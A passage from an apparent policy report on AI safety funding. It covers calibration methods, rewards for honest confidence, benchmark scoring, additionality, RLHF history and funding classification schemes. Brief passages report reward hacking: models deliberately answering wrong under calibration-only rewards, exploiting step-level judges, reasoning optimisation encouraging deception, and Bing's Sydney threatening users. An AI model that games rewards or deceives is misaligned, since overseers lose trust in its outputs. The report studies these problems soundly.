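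Temperature scaling is a very simple remedy. A network computes a score z for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. As *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) sets out, the method first divides every score by the same positive number T, the temperature:

probability of answer k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the scores for three answers are 4, 2 and 0. With T = 1, the probabilities are 87, 12 and 2 percent after rounding. With T = 2, they are 67, 24 and 9 percent. The first answer is still the most probable, but with much less confidence. Researchers choose T by testing different values on examples kept out of the training data.

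Temperature scaling divides a model's output scores by a positive number. This never changes which score is highest, so accuracy stays the same. Any improvement in calibration therefore comes with no change in capability, and no trendline is needed to show this. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the most effective of the methods they compared, on both images and documents, even though it adjusts only one number.

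Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to choose T resemble the ones the network will later be used on, which may not hold for a car in unfamiliar weather. Scaling also does little to improve how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When there are only two possible answers, scaling doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. It could correct model B's overconfidence, but it couldn't turn model A into model C.

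Ren and colleagues mention that people who object to calibration research mostly consider it too easy or not important enough. The first complaint has some merit for image classifiers. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes temperature scaling as popular and widely adopted, so later research has to beat a method that takes almost no effort to apply. A grant that improved on it only slightly would deserve little credit because the improvement was small, not because calibration correlates with accuracy.

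### Deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed a method that changes a model's answers as well as its confidence. Their method trains several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. The networks mostly agree on familiar images, which keeps their combined confidence high, but they tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers it.

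Researchers already used ensembles to raise accuracy, including in ImageNet competitions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues at DeepMind believed they were the first to test whether such ensembles also estimate uncertainty well. They report that the estimates were well calibrated and at least as good as those of more complicated methods.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" calls calibration "orthogonal" to accuracy, but two of its main measures, the Brier score and a logarithmic score, also reward accuracy. The Brier score also favours ensembles, which average their members' probabilities. Suppose three networks give the right answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.81, which average 0.287. The ensemble's probability is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16. The difference, here 0.127, always equals the variance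 of the members' probabilities, so an ensemble does at least as well on this score as its members do on average, and better whenever they disagree.

Averaging forecasts doesn't guarantee better calibration. If two well-calibrated forecasters start from even odds and each reach 80 percent using independent evidence, the combined evidence justifies about 94 percent, so their average of 80 percent is too cautious. Averaging helps neural networks partly because the individual networks are overconfident.

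An analyst would have to separate the capability gains of deep ensembles from the safety gains. Higher accuracy on ordinary test images is a capability gain. Lower calibration error than a single network of equal accuracy would be a safety gain, as would the greater uncertainty that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observed on images of kinds the networks had never seen. The comparison should also account for computation, since five networks need about five times as much as one, and a developer could use that computation for a single larger network.

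### Rewarding honest confidence

Language models can state their confidence in words, and developers can train them to do it well. The usual training for models that reason step by step gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to this reward. If q is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

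reward = y − (q − y)²

If the chosen answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it.

The table shows a model's average reward under three schemes when its best answer has a 60 percent chance of being right.

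| What the model does | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer with 60% confidence | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gives its best answer with 100% confidence | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first scheme's reward doesn't depend on confidence. The second does harm on hard questions, because the model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, created this incentive. A safety measure with no connection to capability can therefore reward a model for becoming less capable.

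The form of the penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty, the honest answer in the example would score about 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the deliberately wrong answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) covers a wider family of combined rewards, in which the reward for a right answer can depend on the stated confidence. It finds that models exploit some of these rewards on practical datasets.

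Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and the team removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. They calculated calibration error by averaging the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of squaring them.

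| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Correctness-only training lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model was right more often, as may have happened with Humanity's Last Exam. The trained model's share of wrong answers and its Brier score are also 0.37. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would get these same results, along with an AUROC of 0.50.

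The combined reward improved the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 at nearly the same accuracy. A model that was right 62.1 percent of the time and gave that figure as its confidence on every question would score about 0.235. Most of the improvement therefore comes from bringing overall confidence closer to actual accuracy, and a small part from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

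On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy barely changed, from 72.9 to 72.7 percent. Accuracy on other subjects was 1.6 points lower than with correctness-only training. A variant that first showed the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8 percent, below the base model's 47.8. Choosing by calibration alone would therefore favor the variant that reduced accuracy on other subjects the most.

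Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the correctness-only model's answers. This did nearly as well as the combined reward on familiar questions, reducing calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.07 without changing the answers. On the six other sets, its error was 0.24, slightly above the combined reward's 0.21. It also requires training and running two large models. Merely prompting the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty helped very little, with an error of 0.34.

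Better-calibrated confidence estimates can also raise accuracy. If a model answers the same question several times, a vote among its answers can give more weight to the confident ones. Damani and colleagues found that this was more accurate than a plain majority vote, so their method has a small capabilities externality, although the gain requires extra computation.

DARPA partly funded this research. An analyst could credit it with a large gain in calibration with almost no change in capability, but the gain may not last. The team tested only one small model, and its confidence was still off by an average of 21 points on unfamiliar questions.

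### Why tests of accuracy reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep hallucinating partly because most benchmarks penalize them for admitting ignorance. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first declines to answer the 40 it doesn't know and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40 and scores about 70, so it would rank higher on a leaderboard despite making about 30 false statements.

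The paper examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. MATH and BBH, two of the twelve benchmarks behind the 2024 capabilities score, are among the nine. This complicates any attempt to hold capability fixed, because a model that learns to stop guessing can score lower on such tests even though it knows as much as before, making a safety gain look like a loss of capability.

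Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 percent the deduction is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which seems to be a slip.) The careful model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser gets 70 − 90 = −20. Testing a model at several thresholds would show whether it declines when it should, without asking it for a number.

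The argument about scoring is simple arithmetic and hard to fault. It is less certain how much of the hallucination in current models it explains, because the paper supports it with theorems and a survey of benchmarks, not by retraining models under the new scoring. The results of correctness-only training on HotpotQA are consistent with it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents it alongside two other explanations, a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs and the tendency of human raters to prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system could answer from a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise say it doesn't know.

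"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that some errors are unavoidable in base models. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A base model that never made such errors would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Declining to answer avoids this conflict, which is one reason to fund research on abstaining even if nobody expects models to learn every obscure fact.

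### Whether abstaining is a safety gain

A model that holds back when it is likely to be wrong prevents harm if something better can take over, as in the systems with backups that the National Academies report recommends. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis program that passes a patient to a doctor when its confidence is low.

Models A and C from the start of this section have the same accuracy and calibration error, but they show how much this can matter. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, and its doctors have time to read 500 and misread 10 percent of those. With model C, the hospital gives the doctors the 500 scans on which the model is unsure. The model makes 50 mistakes on the rest and the doctors make 50, for a total of 100. Model A is equally unsure about every scan, so the hospital has to choose the doctors' scans at random. The model then makes 200 mistakes and the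 doctors make 50, for a total of 250.

That is a safety gain by the engineering definition of risk. It is also a product gain, because a hospital would pay more for model C, but the commercial value doesn't make the patients any less safe. In a chatbot that answers trivia questions, the same ability would be mostly a product gain, since a wrong film date rarely harms anyone. Abstaining also has a downside wherever nobody can take over. A model that declines to advise someone far from a doctor may leave that person worse off than if it had answered with an honest warning.

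Research on abstaining does not help with every kind of risk, since a model with low internal confidence can still deceptively claim to be sure.

The San Diego project aims to make models abstain when they are likely to be wrong about an image. It has a good claim to count as safety research if people use its methods in clinics or vehicles, but a weaker one if they use them mainly in photo-search apps. We can't tell from the abstract alone which it will be.

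## Whether companies would do the work without public money

Who would pay for the San Diego team's methods depends partly on who would use them. A company that sells photo search loses customers when its model mislabels their pictures, so it has a reason to do similar research itself. The argument that safety will improve anyway often depends on such a company doing the work.

Additionality is the extent to which public money pays for work that would not otherwise happen:

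additional work = work that happens with the grant − work that would happen without it

Suppose a government gives a university $600,000 for robustness research, and a company had planned to spend $450,000 on the same problem. If the company then cancels its project, total spending rises by only $150,000, so a quarter of the grant is additional. If the company continues and the two teams try different approaches, all $600,000 is additional. An analyst therefore needs to know how the company would react to the grant as well as what it had planned.

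The effect of a grant also depends on when a company would have done the work and whether it would have published the results. If the company would have done the same work three years later, the grant brings the results forward by three years. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar point about anomaly detection, where they think methods are more mature because researchers started early. If the company would have kept its results to itself, the grant makes them public.

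### What a correlation can't tell a funder

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant, so an analyst has to infer it from other evidence. A high correlation with general capabilities is at best indirect evidence that companies would have done the work anyway, because a property can rise with capability for several reasons.

| Why the property rises with capability | What would happen without new public money | Likely additionality of a new grant |
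|---|---|---|
| Larger models have more of it without anyone working on it | It would keep improving | Low |
| Companies pay researchers to improve it in their best models | It would improve for as long as they kept paying | Low while their interest lasts |
| Developers adopted the results of earlier safety research | Past gains would remain, but new ones might not follow | Low for repeating old work, perhaps high for new ideas |

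The correlation could be 80 percent in all three cases.

A low correlation doesn't show that the work depends on public money either. More capable chat models aren't reliably better at resisting jailbreaks, but companies have good reasons to work on the problem. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which damaged the company's reputation at launch when an alter ego called Sydney threatened users. They suspect that companies do more robustness research than they publish, since describing a defence can help attackers defeat it.

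### Learning from human feedback

RLHF shows how hard it is to judge additionality even in hindsight. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that predicted text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The training had three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to each request, and a second model learns to predict the rankings.
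3. The first model trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By that measure, training on human feedback helped users more than making the model about 135 times larger. The training also lowered scores on some standard language tests, though the team found a way to reduce the losses. A company selling a chatbot would willingly fund such training despite the lower scores, because users prefer the answers.

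OpenAI was still a non-profit with no chatbot to sell when Christiano and others began work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. Delaney and colleagues describe RLHF as a technique that researchers first developed for safety and that also made models more helpful. This history supports the claim that companies take up safety work once it improves their products, but it doesn't show that they would have started it.

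Other firms were already close to the idea behind RLHF. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that recommendation, advertising, search and translation systems all learn from human feedback or users' choices. It is therefore plausible that somebody would eventually have developed RLHF, as Christiano believes, but nobody knows when.

Hendrycks blames the OpenAI alignment team's work on InstructGPT for ChatGPT arriving much earlier than it otherwise would have. He thinks this pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into rival projects.

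Christiano replied that ChatGPT caused so much excitement because OpenAI released it free to anyone, at the company's own expense. He said Anthropic had trained an extremely similar assistant long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, even though the company believed demonstrations would help it raise money. He thought OpenAI had quite possibly created hype deliberately, and he would object to that, but not to safety research that makes products more viable.

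Anthropic's restraint shows that a company could have the technique without setting off a race. But OpenAI might not have had the same success without the technique, since a free chatbot that ignored instructions would probably have attracted far fewer users.

Hendrycks's claim is also hard to combine with a discount for progress that would have happened anyway. If the alignment team brought RLHF forward by years, its work caused any safety benefit and any harm that came from the acceleration. If another team would have done the same thing at the same time, the work added neither safety nor acceleration. An analyst therefore can't discount an RLHF grant in full both for accelerating capabilities and for funding work that would have happened anyway.

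Christiano's mixed project produces ten units of safety and one of capability. If there is a 90 percent chance that a company would have done the same project at the same time, the grant adds an expected 1 unit of safety and 0.1 units of capability. It is then worth 1 − 0.1X, where X is the harm from the acceleration caused by one unit of capability, measured in units of safety. If instead larger models would have supplied nine of the ten units of safety, the project would still add its full unit of capability, so the grant would be worth 1 − X. At X = 2, the grant is worth 0.8 in the first case and −1 in the second.

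How much public money adds also varies within research on human feedback. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on techniques that bring quick benefits, such as RLHF. They are less confident that companies will work on debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge, because it is mostly not ready to use. A public grant for debate would therefore probably add more than one for slightly improving RLHF. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest another neglected direction, modelling lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge instead of users' preferences about how a model does its tasks.

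### Supervising each step of reasoning

Companies have not so far taken over work on step-by-step supervision, also called process supervision, although it looked like a second case of safety research that they would take over. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Training that rewards only the final answer would reinforce that method, while step-by-step supervision would mark the crossing-out as wrong.

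In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained two models to judge solutions, one using only final answers and the other using about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Each model then picked the best of many solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. The step-trained model's choices were correct 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the other model's. The two models had different training data, but a smaller, better controlled experiment also favoured supervising the steps.

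The team presented this partly as alignment research. Supervising each step directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and should make that reasoning easier to follow. The team described the result as a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because the safer method also performed better. MATH is also part of the 2024 capabilities score, so improving on it raises that score.

The usual training for later reasoning models rewards the final answer, although a funder in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that companies would now do the research on checking each step themselves. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists step-level judges among its unsuccessful attempts, because it is hard to define a step or check each one, and easy for a model in training to exploit the judge. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its own reasoning models for outsiders to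 know how much it used the 2023 work in building them. Reasoning models write out their steps, as Lightman and colleagues' model did, but their developers seem to have found a cheaper way to get the performance than checking each step.

Researchers have also become warier of training the reasoning itself. In a survey answer included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai says developers should be careful about putting optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning, especially to remove undesired reasoning, because this can encourage deception. Research on when step-by-step supervision makes reasoning more honest, and when it only makes it look better, might therefore still not happen without public money, even though a company did the best-known experiment.

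### What companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They surveyed company research partly to help other funders avoid duplicating it. They included a paper if it met three conditions:

- Anthropic, DeepMind (later Google DeepMind) or OpenAI published it on its website, or its first author gave one of them as an affiliation.
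- It came out between January 2022 and July 2024.
- It was relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents.

They put each of the resulting 80 papers in the category that fitted it best, then asked whether companies' incentives would change, considering reputation, regulation and how useful the research would make the companies' products.

| Category | Papers | Expected change in company research |
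|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design (such as formal proofs of how a system will behave) | 2 | Likely to stay neglected |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some increase |
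| Model organisms (models built to show a dangerous trait for study) | 1 | Likely to stay neglected |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Likely to stay neglected |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Some increase |

The largest category of papers has the clearest commercial value, as one would expect if companies take over research that improves their products. Interpretability, the second largest, fits this pattern less well because its commercial benefits are only indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than ordinary business incentives.

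Their prediction about model organisms already looks doubtful, though they allowed that Anthropic might continue this research against its incentives. The Future of Life Institute reports that by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all supplying mentors for outside researchers in areas that included model organisms and control. The listed mentoring topics didn't include multi-agent safety.

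The Future of Life Institute also counts safety publications, using Zach Stein-Perlman's list, which it extended to May 2026. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta and 4 from Alibaba, but none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The yearly total rose from 22 in 2023 to 40 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, with another 24 in the first five months of 2026. So a funder who assumes that companies will do the work is relying mostly on Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

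That count can't show whether companies take over work that improves performance, because it excludes capability-focused research and all papers on hallucinations. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a broader sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and had a language model pick out the 1,178 that concerned safety or reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks. The counts below split credit for joint papers among the institutions involved, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

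| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI research | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Accuracy (hallucinations, factual and coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Behaviour (such as sycophancy and persuasion) | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 13% |

Companies wrote a larger share of the accuracy papers than of generative AI papers in general, which gives some support to the idea that they work on performance themselves. They wrote a much smaller share of the papers on medicine and misinformation. Strauss and colleagues also report that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics. Bias tests had low correlations with capability in the 2024 data, so the correlations and the publication record both suggest that public money for bias research would fund work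 companies would not otherwise do.

The accuracy figure is still surprisingly small, given that false answers annoy customers and have led to lawsuits. The 24 papers are less than 2 percent of the companies' research on generative AI. The keyword search must have missed some relevant work, such as papers that mention only calibration. A peer-reviewed version, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026), uses the same papers and period, so it doesn't show whether companies have since published more.

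### Publication is not spending

A more serious problem with all of these counts is that companies don't publish everything they do. Delaney and colleagues point out that safety research that also improves capabilities is commercially sensitive, because competitors could use it. If so, the published record undercounts the research that companies are most likely to take over.

Finke had this problem in a forum post, *how much of ai labs research is safety*. He had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The safety share seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Commenters replied that he had missed a separate Anthropic blog devoted to alignment, and that DeepMind's total included a lot of science unrelated to language models. One added that the figure of interest is safety's share of work on leading language models,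 and that companies publish little of that work. Finke called the link between his measure and what he wanted to know dubious.

The publication counts therefore can't prove that any commercially useful safety research is underfunded, but they do suggest some candidates. Multi-agent safety is the best candidate, since Delaney and colleagues expect it to be valuable as companies deploy more AI agents, yet to stay neglected. If two companies' agents cause an accident together, it may be unclear which company is to blame, so neither has much reason to pay for prevention. The survey somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because its inclusion rules left out relevant work that DeepMind had published.

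Honesty is a weaker candidate, accounting for only 3 of the 80 papers, although Delaney and colleagues call it extremely valuable to companies for making products more useful. They expect companies to pursue it if the technical results are promising, perhaps without publishing. The benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise favours guessing over admitting ignorance, which might make companies slower to pursue honesty.

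Public funding can also add something when companies already work on the same subject. A company that designs its own safety evaluations has an incentive to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues compare this with company accounts, which outside auditors check, but note that evaluators who depend on AI companies for work may also go easy on them. They therefore see value in government support for evaluations, however much evaluation work the companies do.

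Companies pay for some outside research. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created. Because the fund mixes public and private money, it is hard to tell which of the two any project depended on. The credits that companies ordinarily offer researchers for using their models are worth much less. Anthropic usually offers outside safety researchers $1,000 and OpenAI offers up to $1,000, so neither offer could replace even a small NSF grant.

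Company research can also stop. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to do alignment research, to which it had pledged computing power. Among other projects, the team used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in an older model do. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Delaney and colleagues wrote that September that it was unclear whether such work would continue there. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, moved to Anthropic to continue AI-assisted safety research. A funder who had turned down a three-year university project in 2023 because OpenAI was already doing similar work would have lost that reason within a year.

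## How a funder could apply the test, and what it does to the total

In 2023, NSF opened a grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in partnership with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and planned to spend $20 million on it over two years. The programme excluded proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on standard tasks. A discount for correlation with capabilities applies much the same idea later, when an analyst adds up the money.

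### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems rule

The rule would have excluded a team that wanted to train a more accurate pedestrian detector and pointed to the accidents it would prevent, but not a team that wanted the detector to flag when fog had made its readings unreliable. NSF's examples of dangerous failures include unjustified confidence about unfamiliar data, so at least some calibration research was in scope.

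NSF left reviewers to decide what "primarily" meant. Applicants had to describe the system's components, define safety precisely, list the conditions under which the system would be safe, and explain how they would check this. NSF returned proposals without review if any of these parts was missing. For grants above $800,000, it also required experiments with an actual system. But it didn't ask applicants to measure how much their method would raise general performance, so reviewers had to judge that effect from the written argument.

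In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, averaging just under $1 million each. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison planned to detect data that differ from what a system normally receives. A Princeton team planned a supervisor that monitors self-driving cars and home robots and intervenes when necessary. A team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to stress-test power systems against rare events. None of the 11 teams promised higher accuracy on standard tasks in its project summary. We would expect this if the rule worked, but we can't tell how many proposals it stopped without seeing the rejected ones.

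NSF also excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries. This exclusion is odd given the 2024 correlations, in which resistance to jailbreaks and PGD attacks didn't rise with capability. NSF gave no reason in the call and may have left the subject to its cybersecurity programmes. A programme's scope can reflect how an agency divides work between its offices, so an analyst shouldn't treat it as a definition of safety research.

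The exclusion applied more to a purpose than to a technique. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes a funded project that will test its methods on a four-legged search-and-rescue robot. Nikolai Matni, who leads the project, told Mallon that the team might use adversarial training to identify the worst situation the robot could face and prepare for it. A University of Virginia project likewise looks for rare but realistic scenarios that make self-driving software fail. In both cases, the adversary is an engineering tool rather than a real attacker.

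The researchers in the programme soon took a broader view of safety than the call had. In February 2025 they met other specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants counted resilience to adversaries as one of three kinds of safety, and one of the four working groups dealt only with attacks and defences. The report also lists better factuality and logical reasoning in foundation models as critical to safety. A proposal to improve logical reasoning would have been hard to reconcile with the 2023 rule, because capability benchmarks measure reasoning.

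NSF has since archived the programme, and similar exclusions are hard to find among current public funders. The SecureAI call has the opposite position on adversaries, and UKRI welcomes commercial benefits in its call for explainable AI.

The UK's Alignment Project has more money than NSF's programme had. It awarded its first grants to 60 projects in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The department describes alignment research as developing methods that prevent unsafe behaviour "as AI systems become more capable". This description favours problems that will persist as models grow, but a reviewer would need a more specific criterion to reject a proposal that relied on better general performance.

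OpenAI, which contributes to the fund, says in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* that it wants to support research that would matter even if today's dominant methods don't scale. This differs from the concern behind the discount, which is that some research would stop mattering if those methods do scale. OpenAI also said that its money wouldn't influence the choice of projects.

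Both funds include private money. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. If that was the whole private contribution, only $15 million of the planned $20 million was public. The Alignment Project's total of about £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and further sums from Microsoft and others. An analyst who wants a figure for public spending should subtract these amounts before considering any discount for correlation with capabilities.

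### The X-Risk Sheet

A funder that wanted to give reviewers more to work with could borrow from the questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika published in 2022. They call it the X-Risk Sheet, after "existential risk", and designed it for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Six of its 15 questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. In shortened form, they are:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
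- How might it speed up general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks?
- Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, classification, efficiency, reasoning or self-supervised learning?
- Among people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does it improve safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities?

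The first two require written answers, and the rest are boxes to tick. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive. This caveat is needed because the list of general goals is so long, including helpfulness and informativeness, that the box for them would apply to most useful research on chatbots. It would certainly apply to the Rochester project, since the list names self-supervised learning.

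The question about people is about correlation across humans instead of models, and a reviewer can answer it before anyone has built a benchmark. But a skill that correlates with intelligence in people may not do so in AI models, and vice versa, so the answer is only a hint.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five papers, including the one that established adversarial training as a standard defence. They report that the method lowers ordinary accuracy and raises training costs, so it improves safety without advancing capabilities. Asked how it might speed up capabilities, they mention that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. They also tick the box for methods that trade off strongly against capability or economic value, which they take as evidence that developers won't adopt a method unless regulations require it. A funder that looked only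 for low correlations would miss this and might favour methods that nobody uses.

The question about speeding up capabilities is probably the most useful for a grant application, because applicants have to argue against their own project. They have a reason to argue weakly, but a reviewer can partly correct for that by asking them to measure the project's effect on both safety and general capabilities. NSF already required a validation plan, which would have been a natural place for both measurements.

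### Exclusion, partial weight and separate reporting

Once a funder has made the grants, an analyst can exclude a doubtful one from the total, count part of it, or count it in full on a line of its own. Assume again that San Diego's $600,000 grant divides equally between calibration, checking modules and work on hallucinations. An analyst who doubts only the calibration work has these choices:

| Treatment | Amount in the safety total |
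|---|---|
| Exclude the whole grant | $0 |
| Include the whole grant | $600,000 |
| Count calibration at half | $500,000 |
| Report separately | $400,000, plus $200,000 listed as calibration |

Exclusion is the simplest method to apply, but its result is the most sensitive to a single judgement. Two analysts who disagree slightly about whether the grant is mainly safety research end up $600,000 apart, compared with $20,000 if they disagree slightly about the weight for calibration, such as 50 percent versus 60.

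Partial weights give a smoother result, but readers may mistake them for measurements. A total of $500,000 could describe a grant of that size for pure safety research or a larger grant for mixed work, and the reader can't tell which. Reporting the amounts separately keeps that information and lets readers decide whether to count the $200,000 for calibration. But a government with a spending target needs one figure to compare with it, so somebody still has to decide which lines count.

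### How statisticians classify other research

The *Frascati Manual*, first drawn up in 1963, is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD's) guide to research statistics. It recommends sorting government research budgets by the government's purpose for the money, such as health, energy or defence. An analyst can classify a grant this way as soon as the funder makes it, without a benchmark or any results, and later discoveries don't change the classification.

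Classifying spending by purpose would count all of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems as safety spending. But an analyst could reasonably file the Rochester grant under the general advancement of knowledge, because NSF made it through a scheme that helps new researchers get started. Two nearly identical calibration projects could then be classified differently because different programmes funded them. The method also does little to prevent relabelling, since a funder can change a programme's stated purpose as easily as an applicant can add a sentence about harm.

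Aid statistics provide a precedent for partial weights. In 1998 the OECD introduced the Rio markers, named after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, to show which aid projects served environmental goals. For a goal such as limiting climate change, an official gives each project one of three marks:

- 2 if it is a principal objective, meaning roughly that the donor wouldn't have undertaken the project without it
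- 1 if it is a significant objective but not the main reason for the project
- 0 if the project doesn't target it

The European Union adapted this scheme for its own budget, counting 100, 40 or 0 percent of the spending depending on the mark.

The same weights fit FAS's estimates for NSF fairly well. Counting grants mainly about trustworthy AI in full and those with only a partial focus at 40 percent gives

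$80 million + 0.4 × $64 million = $105.6 million

at the low end, and

$120 million + 0.4 × $24 million = $129.6 million

at the high end. Without weights the total is $144 million. This corrects for the fact that some grants are only partly about trustworthy AI, but it does nothing about capability, because a grant for plain accuracy could still have reliability as its stated purpose.

The climate weights have well-known faults. The 40 percent is a convention rather than a measurement, and a project that is 5 percent climate work counts the same as one that is 80 percent. Some countries use other percentages when they report climate aid, so their totals aren't comparable. The marks also record what officials intended, whether or not emissions fell.

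The errors can be large. The European Commission reported that about 20 percent of the EU budget for 2014 to 2020 went to climate action. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, estimated that the true share was closer to 13 percent. Most of the difference came from farm subsidies that the Commission had partly counted as climate spending.

A target for safety spending would create the same temptation. If the target were one third of NSF's AI funding, or $267 million, NSF could reach it from the higher weighted total of $130 million without funding any new projects. It would only have to mark another $343 million of existing grants as having a "significant" safety objective, which would add 40 percent of that amount, or $137 million.

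### Weighting $40 million by correlation

A discount based on correlation at least uses a measurement. The simplest version would be

weight = 1 − capabilities correlation

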